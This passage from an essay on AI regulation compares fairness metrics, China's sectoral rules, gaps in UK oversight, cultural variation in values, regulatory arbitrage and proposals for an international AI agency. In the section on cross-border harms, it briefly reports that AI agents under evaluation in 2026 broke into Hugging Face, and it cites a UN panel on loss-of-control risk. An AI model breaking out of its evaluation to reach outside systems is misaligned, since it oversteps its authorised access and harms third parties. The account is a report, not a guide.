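Park's strongest argument for separate categories is mathematical. A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and a test that counts one kind may miss the other. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a tool finds. If a credit-scoring tool looks for people who would repay, its sensitivity is the share of them it approves. Its *specificity* is the share of would-be defaulters it refuses. *Precision* is the share of the tool's positive results that are correct, which here means the share of approved applicants who repay.

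Park argues that allocative tools should have equal sensitivity across groups because their worst mistake is to turn away people who deserved the loan or the job. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for mortgages and all of them would repay. If the tool approves 800 men and 700 women, its sensitivity is 80 percent for men and 70 percent for women, so it fails Park's test. Removing sex from the data may not help. Amazon removed gender from the CVs it gave an experimental recruiting model, but the model still marked down candidates who had attended certain women's colleges.

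Punitive tools should have high precision, because the worst mistake is to punish an innocent person. Park's example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool had rated 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of the white ones. The developer, Northpointe, replied that its scores meant the same for both groups. Among defendants rated high-risk, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended.

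Both calculations were correct. They differ because the groups had different reoffending rates, 51 percent for the Black defendants and 39 percent for the white ones. If *s* is sensitivity, *t* is specificity and *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, then

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *p*)).

If a tool had a sensitivity and specificity of 70 percent for both groups, these reoffending rates would give it a precision of about 71 percent for Black defendants and 60 percent for white defendants. An imperfect tool cannot have equal sensitivity, specificity and precision for both groups while their reoffending rates differ. A law that requires fairness without specifying a measure therefore leaves someone else to choose one.

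Roughly four in ten defendants whom COMPAS rated high-risk did not reoffend within two years. Park considers that too many for criminal justice, whatever the gap between the groups, and so thinks both sides in the dispute over the tool asked the wrong question.

This is good evidence that a single numerical test would not suit every use. It is weaker evidence against a general law, because the AI Act does not prescribe a single test and its technical standards could set different measures for different uses.

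Park's choice of measure for allocative tools is also hard to apply. To calculate sensitivity, a bank must know how many of the people it refused would have repaid, which it cannot observe because it never lent to them. It can estimate the number, or lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse, but the estimate is uncertain and the lending costs money. His reasoning also fits a contest for ten jobs better than it fits mortgages, because he assumes that allocative tools rank people against each other for something scarce, while a bank may approve everyone who scores above a fixed cut-off.

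Park also wants explanations to suit the person who asks. An applicant rejected for having too many credit cards might want to know how many he would have to cancel. A full list of the model's settings would be less useful to him and could help other applicants manipulate their scores.

Under Park's plan, legislatures would set the objective for each category and industry standards would supply the measurements. Industry experts can update a standard faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but they have an interest in easy tests. The Carnegie Endowment raised this concern about the European standards that the AI Act relies on, and it applies at least as much to Park's plan. The choice between sensitivity and precision determines who suffers from a tool's mistakes, so the companies that sell the tool should not make that choice alone.

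### China's sequence of rules

China has gone further than any other large country in writing rules for particular technologies. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued the main ones with other ministries. Park gives the dates of the first three.

| Subject | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; avoid unfair prices and excessive demands on delivery workers |
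| Deep synthesis, such as face-swapped video and cloned voices | January 2023 | Get consent before altering someone's face or voice; mark synthetic content |
| Generative AI services for the public | August 2023 | Use lawful training data; prevent prohibited output; pass a security assessment where the service can influence public opinion |
| Facial recognition | June 2025 | Offer alternatives to face scans; file details with regulators when storing 100,000 or more people's facial data |
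| Labels on AI-generated content | September 2025 | Add visible or audible labels and hidden data that identifies the source |

Each regulation responded to a particular complaint or fear. The rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, followed public anger about delivery apps that set workers almost impossible deadlines. They also require companies to spread "positive energy", meaning content the Communist Party approves of. The Carnegie Endowment points out that it would make no sense to apply a rule on delivery workers' workloads to software that generates video, or a rule requiring consent for voice cloning to a delivery app.

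Chinese regulators built on their earlier rules for each new technology. The recommendation rules created the shared registry, where companies whose algorithms can influence public opinion report details such as their sources of training data and possible security risks. Regulators used the registry again for deep synthesis and then for generative AI. For generative AI they added a review before public launch, and in February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee published detailed tests for that review. A company has to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data by hand and prepare a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model should refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer.

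The labelling rules divide the work in a similar way. The company that generates an image embeds hidden data in the file, and the platform where somebody posts the image checks for that data. If the platform finds it, it tells viewers that the image is AI-generated. If it finds none but detects other signs of AI, it labels the image as suspected AI-generated content. The first duty makes the second easier to carry out, which would be harder to arrange if separate regulators had written the two duties without consulting each other.

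China's rules categorize AI by technology, so they group some uses that Park's scheme would separate. The recommendation rules treat pricing and assigning deliveries alike because both depend on software that ranks or selects options. Under Park's scheme, assigning work would be allocative and automated pricing would be autonomous, with different objectives for each. China's method suits regulators who inspect software, while Park's suits those who can recognize unfair pay or prices.

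China's cabinet, the State Council, included a draft of a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, and groups of Chinese scholars published their own versions. The 2025 plan dropped the draft and referred more generally to legislation for the healthy development of AI. In October 2025 the national legislature instead added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, supports research and calls for ethical rules and safety supervision, but it does not create a system of risk classes like the AI Act's. Meanwhile, regulators continued to write narrow rules, including a draft on companion chatbots in December 2025.

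In early 2023 the Carnegie Endowment thought China's narrow rules might become building blocks for a general law, as earlier internet rules had for the 2016 Cybersecurity Law. That has not happened so far. The shared registry may have made a general law less urgent, since it already gives officials much of the information such a law would provide.

### Gaps and overlaps

The most common objection to separate rules is that some uses fall outside all of them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, raised this objection to the white paper in *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023), which found that regulators covered large parts of the economy only partly or not at all. Recruitment has no dedicated regulator, a patchwork of bodies oversees policing and education, and nobody directly regulates much of what central government does, such as assessing benefit claims. Sanchez-Graells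 (2023), in *UK's 'pro-innovation approach' to AI regulation won't do*, considers the public sector the weakest point of the British plan.

Suppose the software company in the credit-scoring example adapts its tool to rank applicants for supermarket jobs. Equality and data protection law still apply, but there is no counterpart to the FCA that authorises the supermarket to recruit, requires it to compare results between groups or expects independent staff to validate its models. A rejected applicant can go to an employment tribunal, but she again has to find facts that suggest discrimination. The software and the possible harm are much the same as at the bank, but the protection is weaker because of how Britain happened to organise its regulators.

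Regulators may also lack the powers or staff to act even where they have a mandate. A regulator that can punish a bank may have no authority over the company that wrote the bank's software. The Carnegie Endowment warned that sector regulators without money and technical expertise would be "outmatched" by the businesses they oversee. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted regulators to have better funding and a statutory duty to apply the five principles. It also suggested that the government consider an AI ombudsman, so that people would not have to work out where to complain.

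Mandates can also overlap. The UK government's white paper gives the example of an insurer that sets prices with AI. Data protection, equality, consumer and financial law might all apply, and the government accepted that companies could find it hard to identify the relevant rules. Overlap can help, since the FCA may notice a problem that the Information Commissioner's Office misses. It becomes harmful when two regulators make incompatible demands, or when each assumes that the other will act.

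Defenders of separate rules reply that legislators can fill a gap once they find it, and that a narrow rule is faster to write and to correct. Park, drawing on the economics of law, adds that a precise rule takes more effort to write than a vague one but less to apply, so precision is worth the effort when many people must follow the rule. Legislators can write precisely about face-swapped video because they know what it does, but to cover every high-risk system they have to use words like "appropriate".

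China offers the best evidence that separate rules can be made quickly. Its regulators issued their first three AI regulations in about eighteen months. By comparison, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems will begin more than six years later. The Chinese regulators also corrected a rule quickly. Their first draft on generative AI, in April 2023, required output to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. By July they had changed this to a duty to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and had exempted companies that do not offer their systems to the public.

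But the same episode shows how quickly a narrow rule can become outdated. Chinese regulators issued the deep synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT five days later. The rules covered generated text, but the regulators evidently thought them inadequate, because they published a draft for generative AI within five months. China can respond this quickly partly because its ministries can issue binding rules without a parliamentary vote. The Carnegie Endowment observes that some of the rules are also vague enough for officials to demand almost any change they want. This gives companies little of the predictability that Park expects from tailored rules.

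Britain has been much slower to add new rules, although its existing laws applied to AI from the start. More than two years after Labour promised to regulate the most powerful models, the government is still deciding what to require. Even a law on a narrow subject can be delayed if ministers disagree or fear that companies will leave.

Rules that officials can change easily are also easy to undo. The Carnegie Endowment notes that US regulators changed their position between the first Trump administration and the Biden administration on how lenders must explain credit decisions made by algorithms. Although Congress had not changed the law on credit, the protection a refused applicant could expect depended on who was in office.

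## The case for rules that differ by country and culture

Once the EU's high-risk duties apply, a refused loan applicant will have different rights in Lyon than in Leeds, even if both banks use the same scoring tool. Defenders of such differences give four separate reasons, which they often mix together. A people may have a right to make its own rules, or may hold different values from its neighbours. Its government may lack the staff to run a system designed for the EU. Countries may also learn more if they try different rules and compare the results.

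Each reason needs its own evidence. A survey of moral opinions can show that values differ, but not whether a government has enough inspectors.

### Self-government

Tamsin Deasey-Weinstein, who leads work on AI for the Cayman Islands' digital transformation taskforce, objects in *When the framework doesn't fit* that most countries have to follow "rules we had no hand in writing". The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) gives figures that support her complaint. Only seven countries, all in the global North, take part in all seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations, while 118 countries take part in none.

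*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* compares rules made in this way with colonial governments' attempts to impose their customs on the people they ruled. It also warns of "hermeneutical injustice", which people suffer when the available concepts do not fit their experience. Data protection law, for instance, mostly protects individuals. A tribe may have no way to object when a company trains a model on the tribe's sacred stories, because the stories contain nobody's personal data.

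Indigenous peoples make this argument against national governments too. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published the CARE principles for Indigenous data: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. "Authority to control" means that a people, not only its individual members, should decide how others use data about it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, applies a similar idea to language. It trained speech recognition software on recordings it had collected of Māori speakers, but kept control of them instead of releasing them for any company to use.

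A self-governing country can choose the same rules as others. Antigua and Barbuda's government is studying the EU's AI Act with the intention of adopting similar rules, according to the Tony Blair Institute. If its own parliament chose such a law, that would be self-government even if the text matched Europe's word for word. The argument from self-government is weaker where a government does not answer to voters, or where a system built under one country's rules harms people in another.

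Opinion surveys give some support to rules that differ by country. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that, across 25 countries, a median of 53 percent of adults trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States and 27 percent trusted China. Combs reports in *AI anxiety* (2025) that people tended to trust their own country most. But the answers partly reflect what people think of a government in general. In Poland, 61 percent of those with a favourable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17 percent of those with an unfavourable view. People can also want their own government to write the rules and want those rules to match other countries' rules.

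### Governments with few regulators

The Cayman Islands have 89,000 people and no dedicated AI regulator. Deasey-Weinstein thinks a separate one would be "illogical at our scale" and wants to equip existing bodies to do the work. The financial services regulator already understands risk-based rules, and the ombudsman's office already manages compliance across borders. She does not claim that the islands face fewer risks, since they have a large financial industry and residents use the same platforms as people in London or New York.

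She notes that the EU allocated about €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, and that many member states still missed the deadline for appointing authorities. That is a little over €2 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. At the same rate, the Cayman Islands would have about €200,000, perhaps enough to employ two specialists for a year, even though a credit-scoring tool's documentation takes as long to inspect there as in Paris.

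The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, likewise argues that countries' AI rules cannot be "copied and pasted" from elsewhere. It reports that skilled staff are scarce in many poorer countries, partly because they emigrate. Some governments have used older laws in the meantime. In July 2024 Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, $220 million for breaking local data protection law. Two months later, Kenyan courts allowed former Facebook moderators to pursue a $1.6 billion claim under labour law. Both cases show that a state can act against a large technology company without an AI law.

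A government may lack bargaining power as well as staff. India told technology companies to seek approval before launching new AI tools, then withdrew the requirement after the industry objected. India has far more officials than the Cayman Islands, so a staff shortage probably wasn't the main reason for the withdrawal.

Limited capacity is a good reason to vary institutions and deadlines, but a weaker reason to vary how well the law protects people. Deasey-Weinstein agrees: "We are not asking for a lower standard". She wants international standards that suit small countries from the start. These would let a small state rely on tests a larger one has already done, so the argument from capacity partly supports common rules.

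### Learning from different rules

Deasey-Weinstein also wants larger governments to treat small states as "testing grounds for new approaches to governance". She writes that officials in the Cayman Islands can get every relevant decision-maker into one room and revise a pilot within months. She is building a network with counterparts in Malta, Singapore, the Isle of Man and elsewhere so they can learn from each other. Americans have long made a similar case for letting their states experiment.

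Countries can learn little from each other's rules unless governments measure the results in the same way and publish their failures as well as their successes. Suppose one island requires banks to explain refused loans and another requires a loan officer to review them. If officials on both islands count how many refusals the banks later reverse, they can compare the rules. They would also need figures from before the rules began, since one island's banks may already have been making more mistakes.

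This argument justifies different rules only until one has clearly worked better than the others. After that, a country needs another reason to keep a worse rule. The people who live where a rule is tested suffer the consequences if it fails, so they should have a say in whether to test it. Deasey-Weinstein gives good reasons to expect faster learning in small states, but she does not report results from a completed pilot.

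### Different values

The technology ethicist Pak-Hang Wong sees "a domination of Western philosophy, so to speak, in AI ethics", according to ArtsJournal's *Can The Artificial Intelligence Field Learn From Non-Western Philosophies?* He is referring to the weight the field gives to freedom and autonomy. He and other researchers are looking at how Confucianism, Buddhism and Ubuntu could influence AI design.

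Ubuntu is a southern African ethic that understands a person through relationships with others. Archbishop Desmond Tutu put it as "My humanity is caught up, is inextricably bound up, in yours." *From Rationality to Relationality* (Mhlambi, 2020) applies ubuntu to AI and criticises the field for modelling people as separate, rational individuals. A regulator who took this view might require more of a credit-scoring tool than equal error rates. In a village where neighbours guarantee each other's loans, for example, she might ask whether the tool would end that practice and leave people with fewer ties to one another. Ubuntu has already influenced law in South Africa, where the Constitutional Court drew on it when it abolished the death penalty in 1995.

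Official statements of AI ethics differ less than these traditions might suggest. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, reviewed 84 documents. No principle appeared in all of them, but more than half mentioned transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The documents differed on what these principles meant, why they mattered and how to put them into practice. Most came from richer countries, and few or none from Africa and Latin America, so some of the agreement may reflect which countries had written guidelines.

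A forum of Chinese and international scholars reached a similar view in the Berggruen Institute's *Ethics in Digital Governance*. The scholars treated privacy, safety and transparency as widely accepted and asked how to apply them in different cultures. Agreement on a word is a weak basis for a common rule, since two governments can both endorse fairness but measure it differently, as the two sides did in the COMPAS dispute.

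Public attitudes to AI are also similar across countries in some ways and different in others. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, a chapter of an annual report on AI, finds that 59 percent of people across the countries surveyed saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products in 2025, while 52 percent said the products made them nervous. Southeast Asian countries were among the most optimistic. A 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG found that 70 percent of people thought AI needed regulation, and 43 percent thought existing laws were adequate. Many people therefore want some regulation, but these questions do not show which rules they want.

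Some cultural differences call for a different product instead of a different law. In interviews for *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, participants consistently said that people would accept AI systems only if developers respected local culture. A hospital could require this respect when it buys software, whatever national law requires.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of how moral opinions about AI vary between countries is *The Moral Machine experiment* by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018). Visitors to a website saw a driverless car with failed brakes that would kill one of two groups, depending on whether it swerved, and chose which group should live. Each group had one to five characters, and the website varied nine factors, including the characters' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3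 million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

The researchers estimated each factor's effect separately. For age, they calculated

effect = P(young group spared) − P(old group spared).

When the website set young characters against old ones, visitors spared the young about 75 percent of the time and the old about 25 percent, a difference in probability of 0.49. The other strong preferences were for saving people over animals and more lives over fewer.

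The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their scores were on the nine factors, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, where respondents also favoured women and physically fit characters more.

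*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reports scores from the project's website for four countries. The scores for each preference range from 0 for the country with the weakest result to 1 for the country with the strongest, out of 117 countries.

| Preference | United States | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
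| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

These numbers are relative. Japan's zero means that its respondents had the weakest preference of any country in the comparison for saving more lives, not that they had none. If people in the lowest-scoring country saved the larger group 65 percent of the time and people in the highest-scoring country did so 80 percent of the time, those two countries would still score 0 and 1.

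The sample has limits too. Visitors chose to take part and were probably younger and keener on technology than their neighbours. One country in the analysis had 448,125 respondents and another had only 101. Two of the 13 dilemmas in each session focused on age, so 101 people who completed one session each would have made about 200 choices about age, which is enough for a rough estimate but too few to place a country precisely.

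The differences between countries correlate with other data, so they are unlikely to be just noise. The more a country resembled the United States in a separate survey of values, the more closely its respondents' choices matched American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. Respondents in individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more lives.

Other correlations make the preferences look less like settled values. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, perhaps because fewer people there obey traffic rules. People in more unequal countries more strongly favoured characters of high social status. A government that wrote that preference into its vehicle rules would add to the inequality that may have caused it.

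### From preferences to rules

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore a person's age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this affected the results by surveying 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. When other participants could also choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9 percent did.

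Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected in their *Reply* (2020) that the wording had made equal treatment too attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing people and the equal treatment option did not. When Bigman and Gray tried less favourable wording, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, although 92.6 percent still wanted cars to ignore sex.

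The Moral Machine team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to state their preferences directly. A visitor could put a slider in the middle to value both groups equally. Most still favoured the young, but they no longer favoured people of high status. The sliders began at positions estimated from each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced the answers, but the pattern was the same among visitors who had moved the relevant slider.

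Both methods suggest that people do not want cars to favour the rich, but the result for age depends on how researchers ask the question. A legislator who wanted to follow public opinion on age would first have to decide which question measured it. Bigman and Gray surveyed only two Western countries, so their results cannot show whether support for equal treatment varies between cultures.

Even a perfect survey of what people prefer would not show what the law should require. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) accepts the Moral Machine as a summary of cultural preferences, but doubts that anyone can derive morals from such facts alone. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022) takes the milder view that data on preferences can inform decisions, although it is hard to draw moral conclusions from them.

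Germany shows how a government can depart from a popular preference. In 2016 its transport minister appointed an expert group led by a former constitutional judge. The group, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), wrote twenty rules. The ninth strictly prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" in unavoidable accidents. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist, was asked whether a car should hit a child or an older person. He replied that human dignity is inviolable. In 2021 the German parliament barred cars' accident-avoidance systems from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

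Awad and colleagues point out that Germany's rule clashes with the strong preference for sparing the young. They warn that German politicians will have to explain the rule and should expect a backlash the first time a driverless car sacrifices children, but they do not conclude that Germany must change it. Public opinion shows lawmakers what they will have to justify. It also matters because people may not use safer cars if they find the rules for them intolerable.

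### Disagreement within a country

The fourteen experts on the German commission could not agree on whether a car should sacrifice one person to save several. Its ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Parliament did not settle the matter in 2021. An appeal to "German values" cannot supply the answer when experts from the same country disagree about it.

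The Pew survey found the same kinds of splits among the public. About 70 percent of adults in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with about 40 percent in Greece and Italy. Within Germany, 43 percent of supporters of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on this, compared with 78 percent of other adults, a larger gap than the one between Germans and Greeks. In Spain, 54 percent of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

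A national rule therefore overrides many people's values, just as an international rule would. Self-government is a stronger reason than culture for letting rules differ by country, because a democratic country has elections, courts and a parliament through which its people can settle disagreements about values and later change their minds.

### Culture as an excuse

*Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (Wong, 2020) describes two ways governments can also appeal to culture to avoid criticism. Officials may claim that the local culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or that it holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. They could use either claim to excuse mass surveillance, and the people under surveillance may be unable to dispute the claim safely.

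The claim about privacy is doubtful even in China, where foreigners often hear it. In 2019 Guo Bing, a law professor, sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had begun requiring face scans from annual pass holders. The courts ordered the park to delete his data. Chinese rules now require companies to offer alternatives to face scans.

Local conditions can also conceal discrimination. At a conference in Cape Town in 2022, Wang, a visiting fellow at the London School of Economics, met a Black African official whom an automatic gate in East Asia had failed to recognise. She explains that designers in the region often give little thought to skin colour because most residents look similar in that respect. Wang tells the story to show why global rules need to account for local problems. The story also supports a common requirement, since a gate that works only for the local majority fails visitors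 and residents who look different.

Many people propose using human rights to limit how much AI rules can vary from place to place. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022) argues that human rights are valid across cultures to some degree and apply to companies and individuals as well as states. Chatham House, a British research institute, calls human rights a "flexible baseline" that AI governance has largely overlooked. This baseline could build on existing commitments, since most governments have already accepted at least some human rights treaties.

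Critics reply that human rights can carry Western assumptions. *Neuroethics and AI ethics* warns that too much emphasis on shared values may feel to some communities like a type of "colonialism". Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights cannot replace ethical judgement. For example, the rights to privacy and free expression can conflict when a chatbot answers questions about a politician's health, and the Declaration does not specify which should prevail.

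These objections count against using human rights as a complete code for AI, but less against using them as common minimum requirements that local rules may exceed. European human rights law already works in a similar way, leaving governments room to differ on some matters but not others. In 1976 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's seizure of a schoolbook with frank advice about sex, although other European countries allowed the book, because views on morals differed across Europe. In 2023 the court ruled against Russia after Moscow police had used facial recognition to find a man who had staged a peaceful protest alone.

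### What should vary

Rules that differ by country or culture are easiest to defend where people want different things and mostly bear the consequences themselves, as with speech. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, while the American constitution generally protects it, and both countries reached their positions through elected legislatures and independent courts. It may therefore be reasonable to require a chatbot to follow different rules in each. China's requirement that generated text conform to "Core Socialist Values" is harder to defend this way, because citizens cannot vote out the party that defines those values.

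*Is Consent-GPT valid?*, a study of AI in consent to surgery, notes that families make medical decisions together in some cultures. It suggests that a system used there should let several relatives take part while still protecting the patient's interests. A country could therefore let a daughter join the conversation about her father's operation without letting her overrule him.

Expectations of privacy also differ between democracies. In Sweden anyone can ask the tax authority for a neighbour's declared income, which most Germans would consider private. A credit-scoring tool that used published tax records would alarm people in Germany, though it would be ordinary in Sweden. Both countries could still require a bank using the tool to correct a false record.

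Whether a brake works is a different kind of question. After the brakes engage, a car needs a distance of about

*d* = *v*² / (2*μg*)

to stop, where *v* is its speed, *μ* is the grip between tyre and road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres an hour, this comes to about 14 metres on dry asphalt (*μ* = 0.7) and 98 metres on ice (*μ* = 0.1). Norway has good reason to demand tests on ice that Singapore does not need, but the reason is its weather, and Norwegian engineers would get the same result in Singapore if they froze the road. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving treated engineering in this spirit. It wanted international standards for how a car hands control back to its driver, and a harmonised definition of the "safe condition" that a car must reach by itself in an emergency.

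Countries can apply the same safety test to automated cars and still reach different decisions about allowing them. The German commission would license automated cars only if they were expected to cause less harm than human drivers. A fleet that would kill 10 people a year for every 100,000 residents would pass that test in a country where human drivers kill 25 and fail it in one where they kill 3, even if both governments used the same crash data and placed the same value on a life.

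## The case for one international regime

The case for an international regime begins with harms that cross borders. A country that licenses unsafe driverless cars mostly endangers people on its own roads. But if it lets a company carelessly test an AI system that can break into computers, it may endanger hospital patients on another continent, who had no vote on its rules.

A breach in the summer of 2026 shows how such a harm could start. While OpenAI was evaluating a group of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. A UN scientific panel that studied the incident found that a local failure could spread across national borders and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came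 Together in 2026* (2026). The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, but agents that can reach a server there over the internet can also reach one in Kenya.

Supporters of common rules also worry that governments may weaken their rules to attract developers, who can leave countries with stricter ones. Meanwhile, dozens of international bodies compete for the same few experts.

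### How regulatory arbitrage works

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or reshaping an activity so that it falls under weaker rules. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, rector Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to merchants avoiding a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast.

Take an invented example. A developer plans to train a model in country A, which requires three months of outside testing before release. The tests cost $20 million, and the delay costs another $60 million in lost sales. Country B requires no tests, and moving the work there would cost $30 million, so the developer saves $50 million by leaving. In general, it gains by moving if

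*C*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub> > *M*,

where *C*<sub>A</sub> and *C*<sub>B</sub> are the costs of complying in each country and *M* is the cost of moving.

People in country A can still use the untested model online. Their government has lost jobs, tax revenue and the power to inspect the developer, so its ministers have a reason to drop the tests. The table shows why both countries might do so. We assume hosting developers is worth $6 billion in total, and developers go wherever the rules are weaker or divide evenly if the rules are the same. Each country with weak rules causes $2 billion of damage in both countries.

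| Net gain in billions of dollars | B keeps strict rules | B weakens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps strict rules | A: 3, B: 3 | A: −2, B: 4 |
| A weakens its rules | A: 4, B: −2 | A: −1, B: −1 |

A gains by weakening its rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both weaken their rules and each loses $1 billion, when both could have gained $3 billion under strict rules. A treaty could let them keep strict rules, provided each could detect cheating by the other.

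Marwala names no developer that has moved, and governments can partly defend against such moves without a treaty by regulating sales instead of development, as the EU does. A company that trains its credit-scoring tool in country B must still obey the AI Act to sell it in Lyon. This defence fails if the danger arises before any sale, as it did at Hugging Face, or if anyone can download the model for free.

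Fear of how developers will react can also weaken rules, even if no developer leaves, as when Britain's business secretary rejected a law on the most capable models.

### One institution or many

Arbitrage is a reason for common rules, but a single organisation need not write them all. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew on the history of trade, environmental and arms agreements. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), while environmental policy is much less so.

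A regime is a set of principles, rules and procedures, such as those on ozone-depleting chemicals, around which governments' expectations converge. The usual alternative to a single regime is called a regime complex, a network of three or more regimes that address a common issue, have overlapping members and interact in ways that can cause problems.

One argument for centralisation is political power. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with WTO rules, and no environmental body has comparable authority. Separate treaties can also work against each other. The treaty that protects the ozone layer encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. But the WTO example also shows a drawback of centralisation, because a powerful trade body led negotiators to write weaker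 environmental treaties. A central AI body that put growth ahead of safety could weaken safety agreements in the same way.

Efficiency is another argument for a single regime. Hundreds of environmental agreements each have their own meetings, reports and staff. AI governance is developing the same problem, since each organisation needs its own machine learning specialists and each meeting requires travel. A small state or a charity cannot send someone to every meeting.

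The strongest historical evidence against centralisation is that tariff talks took longer as more parties joined. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The negotiations that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to reach a 38 percent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be slow too, because a few states have far more at stake than others and companies know more than governments.

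A central institution may also be hard to reform and vulnerable to corporate influence. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own rule-making in the 1990s, and critics accused the World Health Organization of yielding to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Lobbyists have an easier job if one body makes all the decisions, although rich companies can also afford to lobby a dozen bodies. Expiry dates and scheduled renegotiations would make a central body easier to change.

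Another argument against centralisation is the trade-off between how many countries join and how much they promise. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement replaced most binding obligations with voluntary pledges so that the American president could join without Senate approval. The United States later withdrew anyway, leaving the other countries with the weaker terms.

The historical evidence is less clear on forum shopping, in which governments or campaigners pick the institution most likely to give them what they want. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade and development body to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from poorer countries. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when they abandoned a stalled UN forum and won a ban elsewhere.

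A central body can coordinate policy to prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves. Many trade agreements, for example, eventually merged into the WTO, though this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. Before deciding whether to create one, they recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps. Their examples show what can happen but not how often. They also admit that the WTO's strength may simply have reflected American support. Events since then support that suspicion. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019.

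### An atomic energy agency for AI

The best-known proposal for a central body is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need such an agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computation, require audits and restrict unsafe systems. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the idea the next month. Park describes the UN as exploring this model in 2023, but the final report of the UN's advisory body, in September 2024, did not recommend creating an agency yet.

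The IAEA works mainly by keeping track of nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons and declare their material to the agency. Its inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and check that nothing is missing. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

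Computing hardware is the closest equivalent to uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and training a large model takes many of them. Suppose a model needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations and each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations a second. To finish in 100 days, the developer needs

10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>15</sup> × 86,400 × 100) ≈ 11,600 chips.

If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the site draws about 17 megawatts. Inspectors could find the site from electricity records and compare its chips with the manufacturers' sales.

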